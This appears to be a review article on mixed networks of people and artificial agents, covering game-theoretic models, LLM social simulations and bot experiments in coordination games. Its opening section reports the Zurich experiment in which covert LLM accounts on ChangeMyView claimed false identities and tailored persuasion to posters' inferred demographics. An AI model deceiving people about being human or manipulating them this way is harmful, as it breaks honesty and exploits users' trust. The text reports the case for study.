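# Mixed networks of people and artificial agents: cooperation, norms, trust and governance

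## What a mixed network of people and artificial agents is

A mixed network is a set of people and artificial agents that interact with one another repeatedly. An artificial agent is software that participates in a group, affecting the other members and being affected by them. Such networks exist on discussion forums, in financial markets, on Wikipedia and in workplaces. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists study them as a subject of their own, because a mixed group's behaviour is hard to predict from how people behave among themselves and how the software behaves alone.

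### A discussion thread with software in it

ChangeMyView is a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes how a program called DeltaBot then posts a message confirming the delta and updates a leaderboard. DeltaBot is a bot, meaning an artificial agent that follows simple, fixed rules (people also use the word for any account that software runs). It takes no side in the argument, and its name shows that it is a bot.

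Between November 2024 and March 2025, other software joined these threads. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted comments written by large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without telling the forum's members or moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that the moderators later released. It holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread received just one. In 43 per cent of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that told members about the experiment, the moderators listed a supposed trauma counsellor and a supposed Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

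*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the Zurich researchers' procedure, using as its example a post arguing that teachers in hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. Software first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. Under "generic", the models saw only the post. Under "personalization", another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the reply drew on those guesses. Under "community aligned", the reply came from a model the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas. Each time, the software produced sixteen drafts, an LLM picked one by knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

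These accounts were LLM agents, which are artificial agents whose words and choices a large language model produces. They were also covert agents, since nobody told the people they dealt with that they were artificial. They were not fully autonomous, because a researcher read each comment before it was posted, but the researcher only screened for harm and wrote none of the comments.

Personalized comments won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and community-aligned ones 9 per cent, against about 3 per cent for human comments. The comparison with people deserves some caution because the team randomly assigned only the three AI treatments, while human members chose which posts to answer. The team also dropped every post that its author or a moderator later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The researchers report that no member voiced suspicion that AI had written the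 comments, although Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms. The moderators called their forum "a decidedly human space", although DeltaBot had operated there for years. Their rule forbids undisclosed bots and AI text, and DeltaBot, unlike the experimental accounts, was openly a bot.

### Participants, tools and infrastructure

A lot of software affects a thread without being a member of it. A person who spell-checks a reply, or asks a chatbot for counterarguments and then writes her own, is using a tool. The system that ranks threads on the page is infrastructure.

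*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) covers only machines whose behaviour influences, and responds to, the behaviour of others in the system, and it excludes recommender systems as infrastructure. Mutual influence alone does not quite justify that exclusion, because recommenders also adjust to what people click. But recommenders are not members of the system, since nobody replies to them, bargains with them or wonders whether they will return a favour. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) defines artificial agents more widely and includes recommenders because people respond to their outputs. The wider definition suits a study of AI in society at large, but the narrower one works better for networks, which consist of members and the ties between them.

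The same LLM can be a tool or a participant in the network. It is a tool when it suggests a sentence to a person. It becomes a participant when she lets it decide what to write and send it for her, which researchers call delegation.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes a network as a set of nodes (the members) joined by edges (the links through which they interact), and defines a member's degree as the number of links it has. A poster who trades comments with twelve people, for example, has degree twelve. In some networks, a few members, called hubs, have most of the links, and an agent that is a hub can reach far more people than one with few links.

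Even a few agents are involved in a good share of the possible links. A group of 17 people and 3 agents where everyone deals with everyone has 190 pairs: 136 join two people, 51 join a person and an agent, and 3 join two agents. The agents are 15 per cent of the members but are in 28 per cent of the pairs.

### Three orders of difference

Tsvetkova and colleagues sort the ways in which machines change a group into three orders.

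First-order differences arise because machines behave differently from people. The machines in their review tend to be more predictable and persistent, faster, more precise, better informed about the whole network and harder to influence. People mostly know only what their neighbours are doing, settle for a good enough answer, make mistakes and give in to pressure. Machines can therefore change the collective result even when nobody suspects they are present. ChangeMyView during the experiment is close to a pure example of a first-order difference. As far as anyone can tell, members argued as they always had, but some of the replies they received had been chosen over fifteen other drafts.

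Links that involve a machine differ from links between people. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial, which researchers call the machine penalty, and they feel less gratitude and anger towards it. A compliment that motivates when it comes from a person can seem patronising or empty when it plainly comes from a bot, according to the European Research Council's *Bots, amplification and system-wide effects* (2025), a profile of Tsvetkova's current project. Machines also interact with each other differently. For example, trading algorithms that process the same public news make similar trades at the same moment more than human traders do, which occasionally causes a cascade.

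Third-order differences concern how people treat other people. Dealing with a machine, or watching machines deal with each other, can affect how a person treats the next human they meet, an effect known as spillover. Suspicion alone can cause this, even when no agent is present. For example, a ChangeMyView member who has read the moderators' announcement has a new reason to doubt a stranger's story of abuse, though the stranger may well be a person.

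These effects can conflict. Labelling every agent would spare people some of the suspicion but trigger the machine penalty, while concealing the agents avoids the penalty only until someone finds out. Averaging the behaviour of a mixed group's parts also doesn't give the behaviour of the whole. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which mixed groups behaved differently from both all-human and all-AI groups, and the shape of the network affected the result.

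### The games researchers use

Most experiments and models reduce social life to games, in which each player picks from a few options and everyone's earnings depend on the combination of choices. The two most common problems are social dilemmas and coordination problems. In a social dilemma, each member gains by not contributing, though all are better off if all contribute. In a coordination problem, everyone gains if their choices fit together, but the players may fail to coordinate.

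The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player social dilemma. With typical payoffs (A's points first, then B's) it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

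Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose B will cooperate until A defects and never again afterwards. By defecting, A gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so A does better by cooperating as long as A expects more than one further round on average. Much of the research on artificial agents depends on this effect, because a programmer can give an agent any policy, including one that few people would keep up, such as always cooperating with a partner who never does.

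A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players receive 10 coins each and may put any number into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally, so a player who contributes *c* coins earns

10 − *c* + (2 × total contributions) / 4.

If all four players contribute all 10 of their coins, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each takes home 20. If one player keeps her coins while the others contribute theirs, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each share is 15, so she leaves with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Each coin contributed returns only half a coin to each player, including the one who gave it, so a player always earns more by keeping her coins even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes.

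For coordination, imagine that pairs of players see a picture of an unfamiliar object and each types a name for it, A or B. Both earn a point if the names match and nothing if they differ. Nobody gains by cheating here; the difficulty is guessing what the other will do. A player who expects to meet A more than half the time should say A. Once most members reason that way, the group has a convention, a shared way of speaking or acting that holds because others follow it, like driving on the right. (In other coordination problems people need to differ, as when drivers try to avoid the same crowded road.)

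A few agents that never change their answer can decide the outcome of such a game. If 90 people are split evenly between names A and B, and 10 agents that always answer A join them, a player paired at random will meet A about 55 per cent of the time. Everyone using B would then do better to switch to A. Experiments are needed to show whether real people notice such a small difference.

### How the field developed

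Research on social behaviour towards machines began with studies of one person using one computer. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his collaborators ran experiments under the heading "computers are social actors". In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) they found that very slight cues led computer-literate people to apply social rules to machines, such as the rule that praise from another counts for more than self-praise. People also treated different voices as different agents.

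Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants who rated the lesson on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used an identical computer in another room. The first group seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, as people might with a teacher who asks how the class went.

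Heyselaar (2023) did not reproduce this finding in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She repeated the procedure with 132 people, where the original comparison had used about ten per group, and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. She thinks people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original result may also have been due in large part to chance, and her experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Another possibility she raises is that participants today assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the older pattern will apply to chatbots, which are still new and give far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop.

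By 2019 interest had shifted to how the machines themselves behaved. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying them as "a new class of actors", much as biologists study animals in their habitat. The people who studied these systems were mostly the people who built them, and they measured whether a system did its job, which reveals little about its effects on a community. Companies also kept their code secret. Even with the code, outsiders often could not predict what a system would do among other systems and people, so researchers had to observe its behaviour.

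In 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues shifted the object of study again, from the machine to the group, and called for a "new sociology of humans and machines". They could still describe the algorithms in such groups then as relatively simple, and say that most did not imitate people, apart from malicious social bots and customer-service chatbots.

That description no longer fits LLM agents. A rule-based bot has a fixed set of responses. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that an LLM agent can instead hold an open-ended conversation. It can therefore join activities that consist mostly of talk, such as arguing, negotiating or consoling. It can also pass for a person, as it did on ChangeMyView. Running 33 accounts that each study the people they talk to used to take a staff, but each additional agent now costs little. Jaidka and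 Ahmed note that generative models have drastically cut the cost of tailoring a message to its reader and adapting it as the exchange goes on.

A single line in an equation can describe a bot that always cooperates. Han and colleagues cite models and experiments in which a small fraction of such simple agents changes how a whole population behaves. An LLM agent's strategy is too complex to write down so briefly because it depends on the model, the instructions and the conversation so far, and results from one model may not carry over to its successor.

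The 2026 reviews focus on different aspects of mixed networks. Han and colleagues want mathematical models in which people and machines adapt to each other over time. Hemmatian and colleagues observe that most network research has examined either all-human or all-AI groups, and ask which of its findings also hold in mixed groups. Yasseri and colleagues focus on the possibility that people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel little obligation to cooperate in return.

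### What each kind of evidence can answer

Mathematical models and simulations show what would happen if people and machines followed stated rules, but not whether people actually follow them. A modeller can vary the share of artificial agents from none to nearly all and run thousands of rounds, which would not be feasible in a laboratory.

Laboratory experiments can establish causes. For example, an experimenter can pair some participants with a person and others with a bot, then tell half of each group the truth about their partner and lie to the other half. This separates the effect of what the partner does from the effect of what the participant believes the partner to be. But the setting is artificial, since the stakes are small, participants know each other only briefly, and they are volunteers who know that someone is watching.

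Records of deployed systems cover years of behaviour that people chose for their own reasons. But researchers must first work out which accounts were software, and since nobody assigned agents to groups at random, it is hard to tell whether the agents caused a group's behaviour or merely coincided with it. A field experiment avoids much of this difficulty by using random assignment in a real community, but members may consider the experiment itself harmful, as the Zurich team found.

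Tests in which people try to tell agents from humans measure whether a particular model can pass as human under particular conditions, and their results go out of date quickly. Laws and platform rules set out what companies must do, and designs for identity systems describe what a digital credential could prove, but only records of enforcement and use can show whether these measures work.

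## Mathematical models and simulations of mixed populations

Most mathematical models of mixed populations come from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how animal behaviour evolves. Each person in these models follows a strategy, such as always cooperating, scores points by playing with others, and occasionally copies someone with a higher score, all without reasoning about the game. High-scoring strategies spread through the group, much as useful genes spread through a species. The artificial agents play the same game, but in most models they never copy anyone.

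### How strategies spread by imitation

Suppose a cooperator compares her earnings with a defector's. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, use a standard rule for the chance that she copies him:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (his points − her points)))

The number β, called the strength of selection, sets how much the difference in earnings affects whether she copies him. At β = 0, she copies him half the time, whatever they earn. If he earns one point more than she does, she copies him 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. Weak selection could describe cautious people, or people who barely notice what others earn.

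Copying eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, because nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. Modellers therefore let someone occasionally try a different strategy at random. The chance that this new strategy spreads to the whole group is its fixation probability. In a group of 100 where people copy at random, this probability is 1 in 100, because each member's strategy is equally likely to be the one that survives.

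The fixation probability of cooperation, ρC, is the chance that a lone cooperator takes over a group of defectors. The fixation probability of defection, ρD, is the chance that a lone defector takes over a group of cooperators. In the long run, the group spends a fraction ρC / (ρC + ρD) of its time cooperating. If ρC is 2 per cent and ρD is 1 per cent, the group is twice as likely to switch to cooperation as to switch back, so it cooperates two thirds of the time.

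### How many agents a network needs

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) add agents to such a model in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. Every member of the network has the same number of neighbours, *k*. Agents occupy a share *p* of the positions, chosen at random, and follow one fixed rule. People play with all their neighbours, human and artificial. Occasionally, one person copies the strategy of a human neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours with higher payoffs.

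The simplest game they treat is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, and a defector does nothing. Neutral agents leave their neighbours' earnings alone. Tit-for-tat-like agents answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. With *b* = 3.5 and *c* = 1, a person earns the following from each neighbour:

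| | Human cooperator | Human defector | Neutral agent | Tit-for-tat-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 2.5 (*R*) | −1 (*S*) | 0 | 2.5 |
| **She defects** | 3.5 (*T*) | 0 (*P*) | 0 | 0 |

A network helps cooperators even without artificial agents. Since people copy their neighbours, cooperators tend to end up next to other cooperators and earn *R*, the reward for mutual cooperation, from them. A well-known result is that this clustering is enough for cooperation to prevail if the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost, *b*/*c*, is greater than the number of neighbours each person has, *k*. With four neighbours each and a ratio of 3.5, clustering is not quite enough.

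Fu and colleagues derive what the agents change. Cooperation holds more than half the time if this sum is positive:

(*k* + 1)*R* + (*k* − 1)*S* − (*k* − 1)*T* − (*k* + 1)*P* + *p*(*k* − 1) × [2(αC − αD) + (*T* − *R*) + (*P* − *S*)]

The first four terms describe play among people. *R* and *P*, the payoffs between people who act alike, have the larger weight because such people tend to be neighbours. In the example these terms add up to 5 × 2.5 − 3 × 1 − 3 × 3.5 − 5 × 0 = −1, so defection has a slight advantage.

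The remaining terms are the agents' contribution. αC is what an agent gives a cooperator and αD is what it gives a defector, so their difference measures how much better agents treat cooperators. (*T* − *R*) + (*P* − *S*) is the sum of what a person gains by defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. This sum favours cooperation because each agent takes the place of a human neighbour whom a defector could exploit.

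For tit-for-tat-like agents, the square bracket is 2 × 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 7, so their contribution is *p* × 3 × 7 = 21*p*. This outweighs the −1 once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent of the network. For neutral agents, the bracket is 2, the contribution is 6*p*, and the threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. In a network of 800, exceeding the threshold takes 39 tit-for-tat-like agents or 134 neutral ones.

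These thresholds are low because the example was already close to cooperative. If the benefit is 2 instead of 3.5, the same formula gives thresholds of 33 per cent for tit-for-tat-like agents and 67 per cent for neutral ones.

The sum keeps growing as agents are added, but cooperation does not, because the full formula for its long-run level multiplies the sum by factors that shrink as *p* rises. One of these factors is the average of 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of human neighbours a person has. Someone with only one human neighbour copies that neighbour whatever he earns, so payoffs no longer affect what spreads. In a network made almost entirely of agents, cooperation and defection would each prevail half the time by chance alone. Cooperation therefore peaks at an intermediate share of agents, between 40 and 50 per cent in this example.

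The size of the effect depends on the agents' rule. Fu and colleagues simulated this game on a network of 800 with β = 0.002. At those settings, their formula gives a long-run cooperation level of about 42 per cent with no agents, 56 per cent with the best share of neutral agents and 78 per cent with the best share of tit-for-tat-like agents. Their simulations agree well with the formula until agents outnumber people.

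### Agents that copy people

In the network model, agents help most by treating cooperators better than defectors. Hintze and Adami (2024) reach a similar conclusion for groups in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. They simulated a public goods game with 1,024 players in groups of five. Each player contributed one coin with some probability, and the pot was multiplied by *r*. Agents replaced a share ρ of each player's partners. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations, and players with higher scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation.

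In a group of *n*, a player gets back *r*/*n* for each coin she contributes. She loses money by contributing unless *r* is at least *n*, which is 5 here. The others' choices don't change this, because she gets her share of the return on their coins whether or not she contributes.

When the agents always contributed, the pot was larger but the players' threshold stayed at 5. The same happened when each player could set how often the agents around her contributed. Players made the agents contribute, which cost the players nothing, and kept their own coins. In the paper, this left the players' threshold unchanged, though a Michigan State University press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes it as making the situation worse.

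The threshold fell only when agents copied the player. A player who contributes then brings in the coins of ρ(*n* − 1) agents along with her own, and contributing pays if

*r* ≥ *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)).

Replacing a quarter of a player's partners with copying agents lowers the threshold from 5 to 2.5, and replacing half lowers it to about 1.7. In a group of four with a doubled pot, a player needs only one copying agent among the three partners to break even. Fu and colleagues' threshold for tit-for-tat-like agents can be rearranged into this form, with *b*/*c* in place of *r* and the number of neighbours in place of the group size. Both models rely on agents that reciprocate each person's behaviour.

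Hintze and Adami make copying people easier for their agents than it would be in practice. The agents are given each player's exact probability of contributing. Each game also counts toward only one player's score, and all the agents in the group copy that player. The players take turns in this role. In a real group of three people and two agents, each agent would have to base its single contribution on three people, so each person would have much less influence over it.

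### Fairness between unequal roles

Both of these games treat all players alike, but an employer and a job applicant have different powers. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) model such a relationship in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, using the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the model, proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept anything. Each role has 100 people, who copy only people and agents in the same role.

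Agents that always offered half did little good. A receiver who accepts anything earns as much from a generous agent as one who insists on half, and earns more when a human proposer makes a low offer. People therefore had no reason to start insisting on half, and low offers remained profitable. Under strong selection (β = 100), generous agents had no effect in either role. Agents that insisted on half as receivers did better because they made low offers less profitable, but it took about 58 of them.

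The most efficient agents were proposers that offered half only to receivers who would refuse anything less, and a tenth to everyone else. Strict receivers therefore earned more, and about eight of these proposers were enough. But the proposers must know in advance what each receiver will accept. They were also more sensitive to the stakes. A fair outcome was almost certain in about half of the parameter combinations tested, compared with 88 per cent for the unconditional agents. This comparison somewhat favours the unconditional agents, because their tests included combinations of agents in both roles.

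### Whether unconditional cooperators help

In some of the models that Han and colleagues cite, a few agents that always cooperate stabilise cooperation, but Hintze and Adami find that such agents leave people's behaviour unchanged. The formula from Fu and colleagues supports Hintze and Adami's finding. An agent that always cooperates gives a cooperator a payoff of 2.5 and a defector 3.5, so 2(αC − αD) is −2. This cancels the +2 that agents contribute by replacing human neighbours. The sum therefore stays at −1 however many agents join, and cooperation never holds more than half the time.

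The models disagree mainly because some let people copy agents and others don't. In Hintze and Adami's simulation, and in the basic version of Fu and colleagues' model, people copy only other people. In Booker and colleagues' model, people can also copy agents, which makes an agent that always cooperates a permanent role model because nobody can convert it to defection.

The effect of a permanent role model, an agent that always cooperates, depends on the strength of selection, β. If such agents make up 10 per cent of a very large population and cooperating costs 1 point, Booker and colleagues' equation gives full cooperation among people at β = 0.1, about 6 per cent at β = 1 and less than 0.1 per cent at β = 5. When selection is strong, people give earnings a lot of weight, and they see that the helpful agent earns less than the defector next to it. Agents that cooperate only with cooperators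 do better under strong selection because they change what people earn.

Si, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*. In groups where everyone interacts with everyone, agents that nearly always cooperated increased cooperation when imitation was weak and had no effect when it was strong. On a grid where each member has eight neighbours, adding cooperative agents reduced cooperation in mild dilemmas, where human cooperators otherwise survived by clustering together. A likely reason is that a defector beside such an agent earns well without having to exploit a human, and the defector's neighbours then copy it.

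On the grid, the agents' effect also depended on how people chose. The agents did harm when people either picked one action outright or had a fixed degree of cooperation, but helped when people chose afresh in each round with some probability of cooperating.

*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) models agents that don't play the game themselves and only alter their neighbours' payoffs. In some conditions cooperation was lower than with no agents, because the agents around a cluster of cooperators reduced what the cooperators earned.

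### What the models leave out

Fu and colleagues derived their results for very weak selection. At β = 0.002, an extra point makes a neighbour only 0.2 per cent more likely to attract an imitator. They leave stronger selection for further work, and the results on unconditional cooperators are a good reason to study it. All these models also describe the very long run. In Song and colleagues' model, a single strict receiver eventually makes both populations fair under weak selection, but the result does not show how long this would take.

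The models mostly give agents fixed rules and treat them as independent. Han and colleagues point out that a company may own many agents and coordinate them, and suggest models with a separate level for owners. The network example shows the risk of such coordination. If one update turned all the tit-for-tat-like agents, at their best share of about 41 per cent, into unconditional cooperators, long-run cooperation would fall from 78 to about 46 per cent. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proposes letting the agents evolve as well, instead of giving them fixed rules.

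Whether agents are placed at random matters most in networks with hubs. Booker and colleagues got similar results on a grid and on a network with hubs, but they placed agents at random in both and warn that putting them at the hubs could change the outcome drastically. In supplementary simulations, Fu and colleagues placed LLM agents at hubs and still found a minimum share and an intermediate optimum. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports mixed results on placement from the laboratory experiments with bots that inspired much of this modelling.

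Finally, people in most of these models treat an agent exactly as they would a person. The appendix to Booker and colleagues' paper allows the strength of selection to differ between copying agents and copying people, but the main results set the two equal. This assumption matters most for agents that cooperate unconditionally. In that model they help only by being copied, so they can no longer help if people stop copying a partner once they know it is software.

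Experiments differ on how people respond to artificial agents. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on an agent's behaviour, not its identity. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, while people in Japan did not. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which agents instructed to be fair drew as much cooperation as humans did, but agents instructed to be cooperative did not. To reproduce these results, a model needs simulated people who respond both to whether a partner is labelled as human or AI and to how it behaves.

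### Language models in place of people

An imitation rule leaves out most of what people do on a forum, such as reading a post and deciding whether its author is worth following. Some researchers therefore use LLMs to simulate the people, an approach they call generative social simulation. Every participant in such a simulation is artificial, so the results apply to people only as far as the LLMs behave like them.

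Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple social media platform this way in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. Each of its 500 users had a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey, with details such as age, income, religion and party. An LLM expanded each profile into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts. GPT-4o-mini made the users' decisions in the main runs.

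The platform developed three familiar problems. About 92 per cent of follower links joined users on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts got 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, although this correlation was weak (0.11 on average, and close to zero in one of the five runs). Two other models, a small Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, produced the same patterns.

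Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies in a more extreme form than a real platform would accept. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one user has nearly all of them.

| Change to the platform | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show the newest posts from other accounts instead of popular ones | Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the largest account from 203 followers to 56; partisan users gained a larger advantage |
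| Rank much-reposted posts lower | The largest account fell to 132 followers; political sorting did not change |
| Rank posts from the other political side higher | Little effect |
| Rank posts higher for empathy and reasoning | Links across political sides rose from about 8 to 13 per cent and partisan users lost much of their advantage; inequality rose slightly |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the network, though users followed and reposted more |
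| Hide biographies | Little effect |

The authors conclude that the problems may come from the way social networks grow. People repost what provokes them, reposts show them new accounts to follow, and those accounts then shape what they see next. The authors add that the problems appeared without any recommendation algorithm. That is not quite right, because half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from strangers. In the newest-first version, which is a better test, political sorting persisted, which supports their argument. But much of the inequality disappeared, so ranking by popularity caused a good part of it.

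### Whether the stand-ins behave like people

Researchers have detailed records of how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they can compare language models with people directly. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds. They labelled the choices "blue" and "yellow" to keep the models from recognising the game, and told each model to act as a human with limited ability to calculate. They then compared the results with those of an earlier experiment that had about 90 people in each condition.

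People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed, which fits the usual effect of repeating the game with one partner. The models did not reproduce this difference. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones. Phi cooperated less with a fixed partner (28 per cent) than with changing ones (50 per cent).

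The test is limited because each result comes from a single series of 100 rounds, the "changing partners" were really one opponent without a memory, and the models were small and far from the strongest available. But *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a broader test, also found large differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of its models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent. All either cooperated much more than people or never cooperated.

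The same benchmark tested whether contributions in a public goods game declined over time, as they typically do among people. Only one of twelve models reproduced this decline, although ten formed conventions. A simple equation that assumes people contribute if others do reproduced it well, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent of the coins each player could give. An LLM that writes convincing posts can therefore still be a worse model of how people cooperate than a simple equation.

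Networks don't seem to affect LLMs the way they affect people either. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* used LLM agents to repeat an earlier experiment on people arranged in a ring, and found that the network failed to sustain cooperation. The model of Fu and colleagues relies on cooperators gaining an advantage from being next to each other, and this advantage may therefore be missing when LLMs stand in for people.

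Simulations may still predict the direction of a change's effect on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) ran 13,835 LLM agents on a simulated platform and tested three ways of getting users to engage with verified news: adding more of it, ranking it higher and attaching celebrity endorsements. All three worked, and ranking had the largest effect. Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and the effect was similar in size for a given amount of added news. The researchers made this comparison only for adding news, so no human data yet support the finding that ranking works best.

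## Laboratory networks with simple bots added

Nicholas Christakis, who co-authored the network model described above, and his colleagues added simple bots to networks of paid volunteers in experiments published in 2017, 2020 and 2024. Each bot followed a rule that fits in a sentence or two, so the researchers could vary one feature at a time, such as how often a bot acted at random or how many links it had.

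### How a group gets stuck

Suppose four people stand in a chain, and each must wear a different colour from the people next to them. They have only red and green, and each sees only their neighbours. At the moment they are wearing red, green, green, red, so the two in the middle are in conflict. One person could change colour in four ways:

| Who changes | Result | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | red, green, green, red | 1 |
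| First | green, green, green, red | 2 |
| Second | red, red, green, red | 1 |
| Third | red, green, red, red | 1 |
| Fourth | red, green, green, green | 2 |

No single change reduces the number of conflicts, so if people change colour only when it helps, all four stay as they are and the group never solves the problem. But suppose the second person switches to red anyway. She now conflicts with the first person instead of the third. The first person has no other neighbour, so he switches to green. The chain becomes green, red, green, red, which is a solution.

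The second person's move was "wrong" only in the sense that it gained her nothing. If people tossed a coin whenever two colours were equally good, the chain would eventually become unstuck. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) shows that the smallest two-colour network that can stay stuck despite such coin tosses has six members. It gets stuck when two linked members in the middle are both green and each has two other neighbours, all red. A middle member who switched to red would have two conflicts instead of one, and the four outer members have no conflict to fix. To escape, someone must make a move that temporarily increases the number of conflicts. From random starting colours, this network gets stuck 24 per cent of the time.

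Groups can also get stuck when people want to match. Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, call a split group gridlocked when everyone in it already agrees with most of their neighbours. For example, if two sets of three friends are connected by a single friendship and each set has settled on a different restaurant, nobody has a reason to switch. They prove that this kind of gridlock cannot occur when everyone is linked to everyone else, so it depends on people seeing only part of the group.

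### Noise and placement in the colouring game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether bots that sometimes act at random could free people from such traps. In 2015 and 2016 they recruited 4,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran 230 networks of 20 members. They built each network by adding members one at a time, each joining with two links, so that a few members ended up with many links.

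Players chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time. They saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. Every network had at least six solutions, and some had thousands. Each player received $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time. The bonus disappeared if the group still had a conflict after five minutes, so everyone wanted the same outcome.

In 180 of the networks, bots took three of the 20 places. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time, a bot switched to the colour that was least common among its neighbours, or kept its colour if no other was less common. The researchers set the bots' noise, the chance that a bot ignored this rule and picked a colour at random, at 0, 10 or 30 per cent. A bot with 10 per cent noise made a random pick about every 15 seconds. The researchers placed the bots in the three positions with the most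 links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. Nobody told the players about the bots.

Twenty groups played under each combination, and another 30 groups had no bots. The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the share of groups that found a solution and the median time they took, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds:

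| Bots' positions | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |
| Fewest links | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |

Without bots, 67 per cent of groups found a solution, and the median time was 232.4 seconds. Placing bots with 10 per cent noise in the most connected positions raised the share to 85 per cent and cut the median to 103.1 seconds. This was the only combination of noise and position that differed significantly from people alone (P = 0.015). If the bots had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5 per cent of the time.

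Adding bots therefore did not help in itself. In seven of the nine combinations, fewer groups succeeded than without bots, although these differences could be chance. Groups with very noisy bots in the least connected positions had the shortest median time, 71 seconds, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and the overall difference from people alone was not significant (P = 0.285). With only 20 groups per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect there.

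The positive result also deserves some caution, because making nine comparisons raises the odds of a false positive. A strict correction multiplies the P value by nine, which gives 0.135. But some networks are much easier to colour than others, and when the researchers allowed for this, the uncorrected P value fell to 0.005, which stays below 0.05 after the same correction. The central, slightly noisy bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

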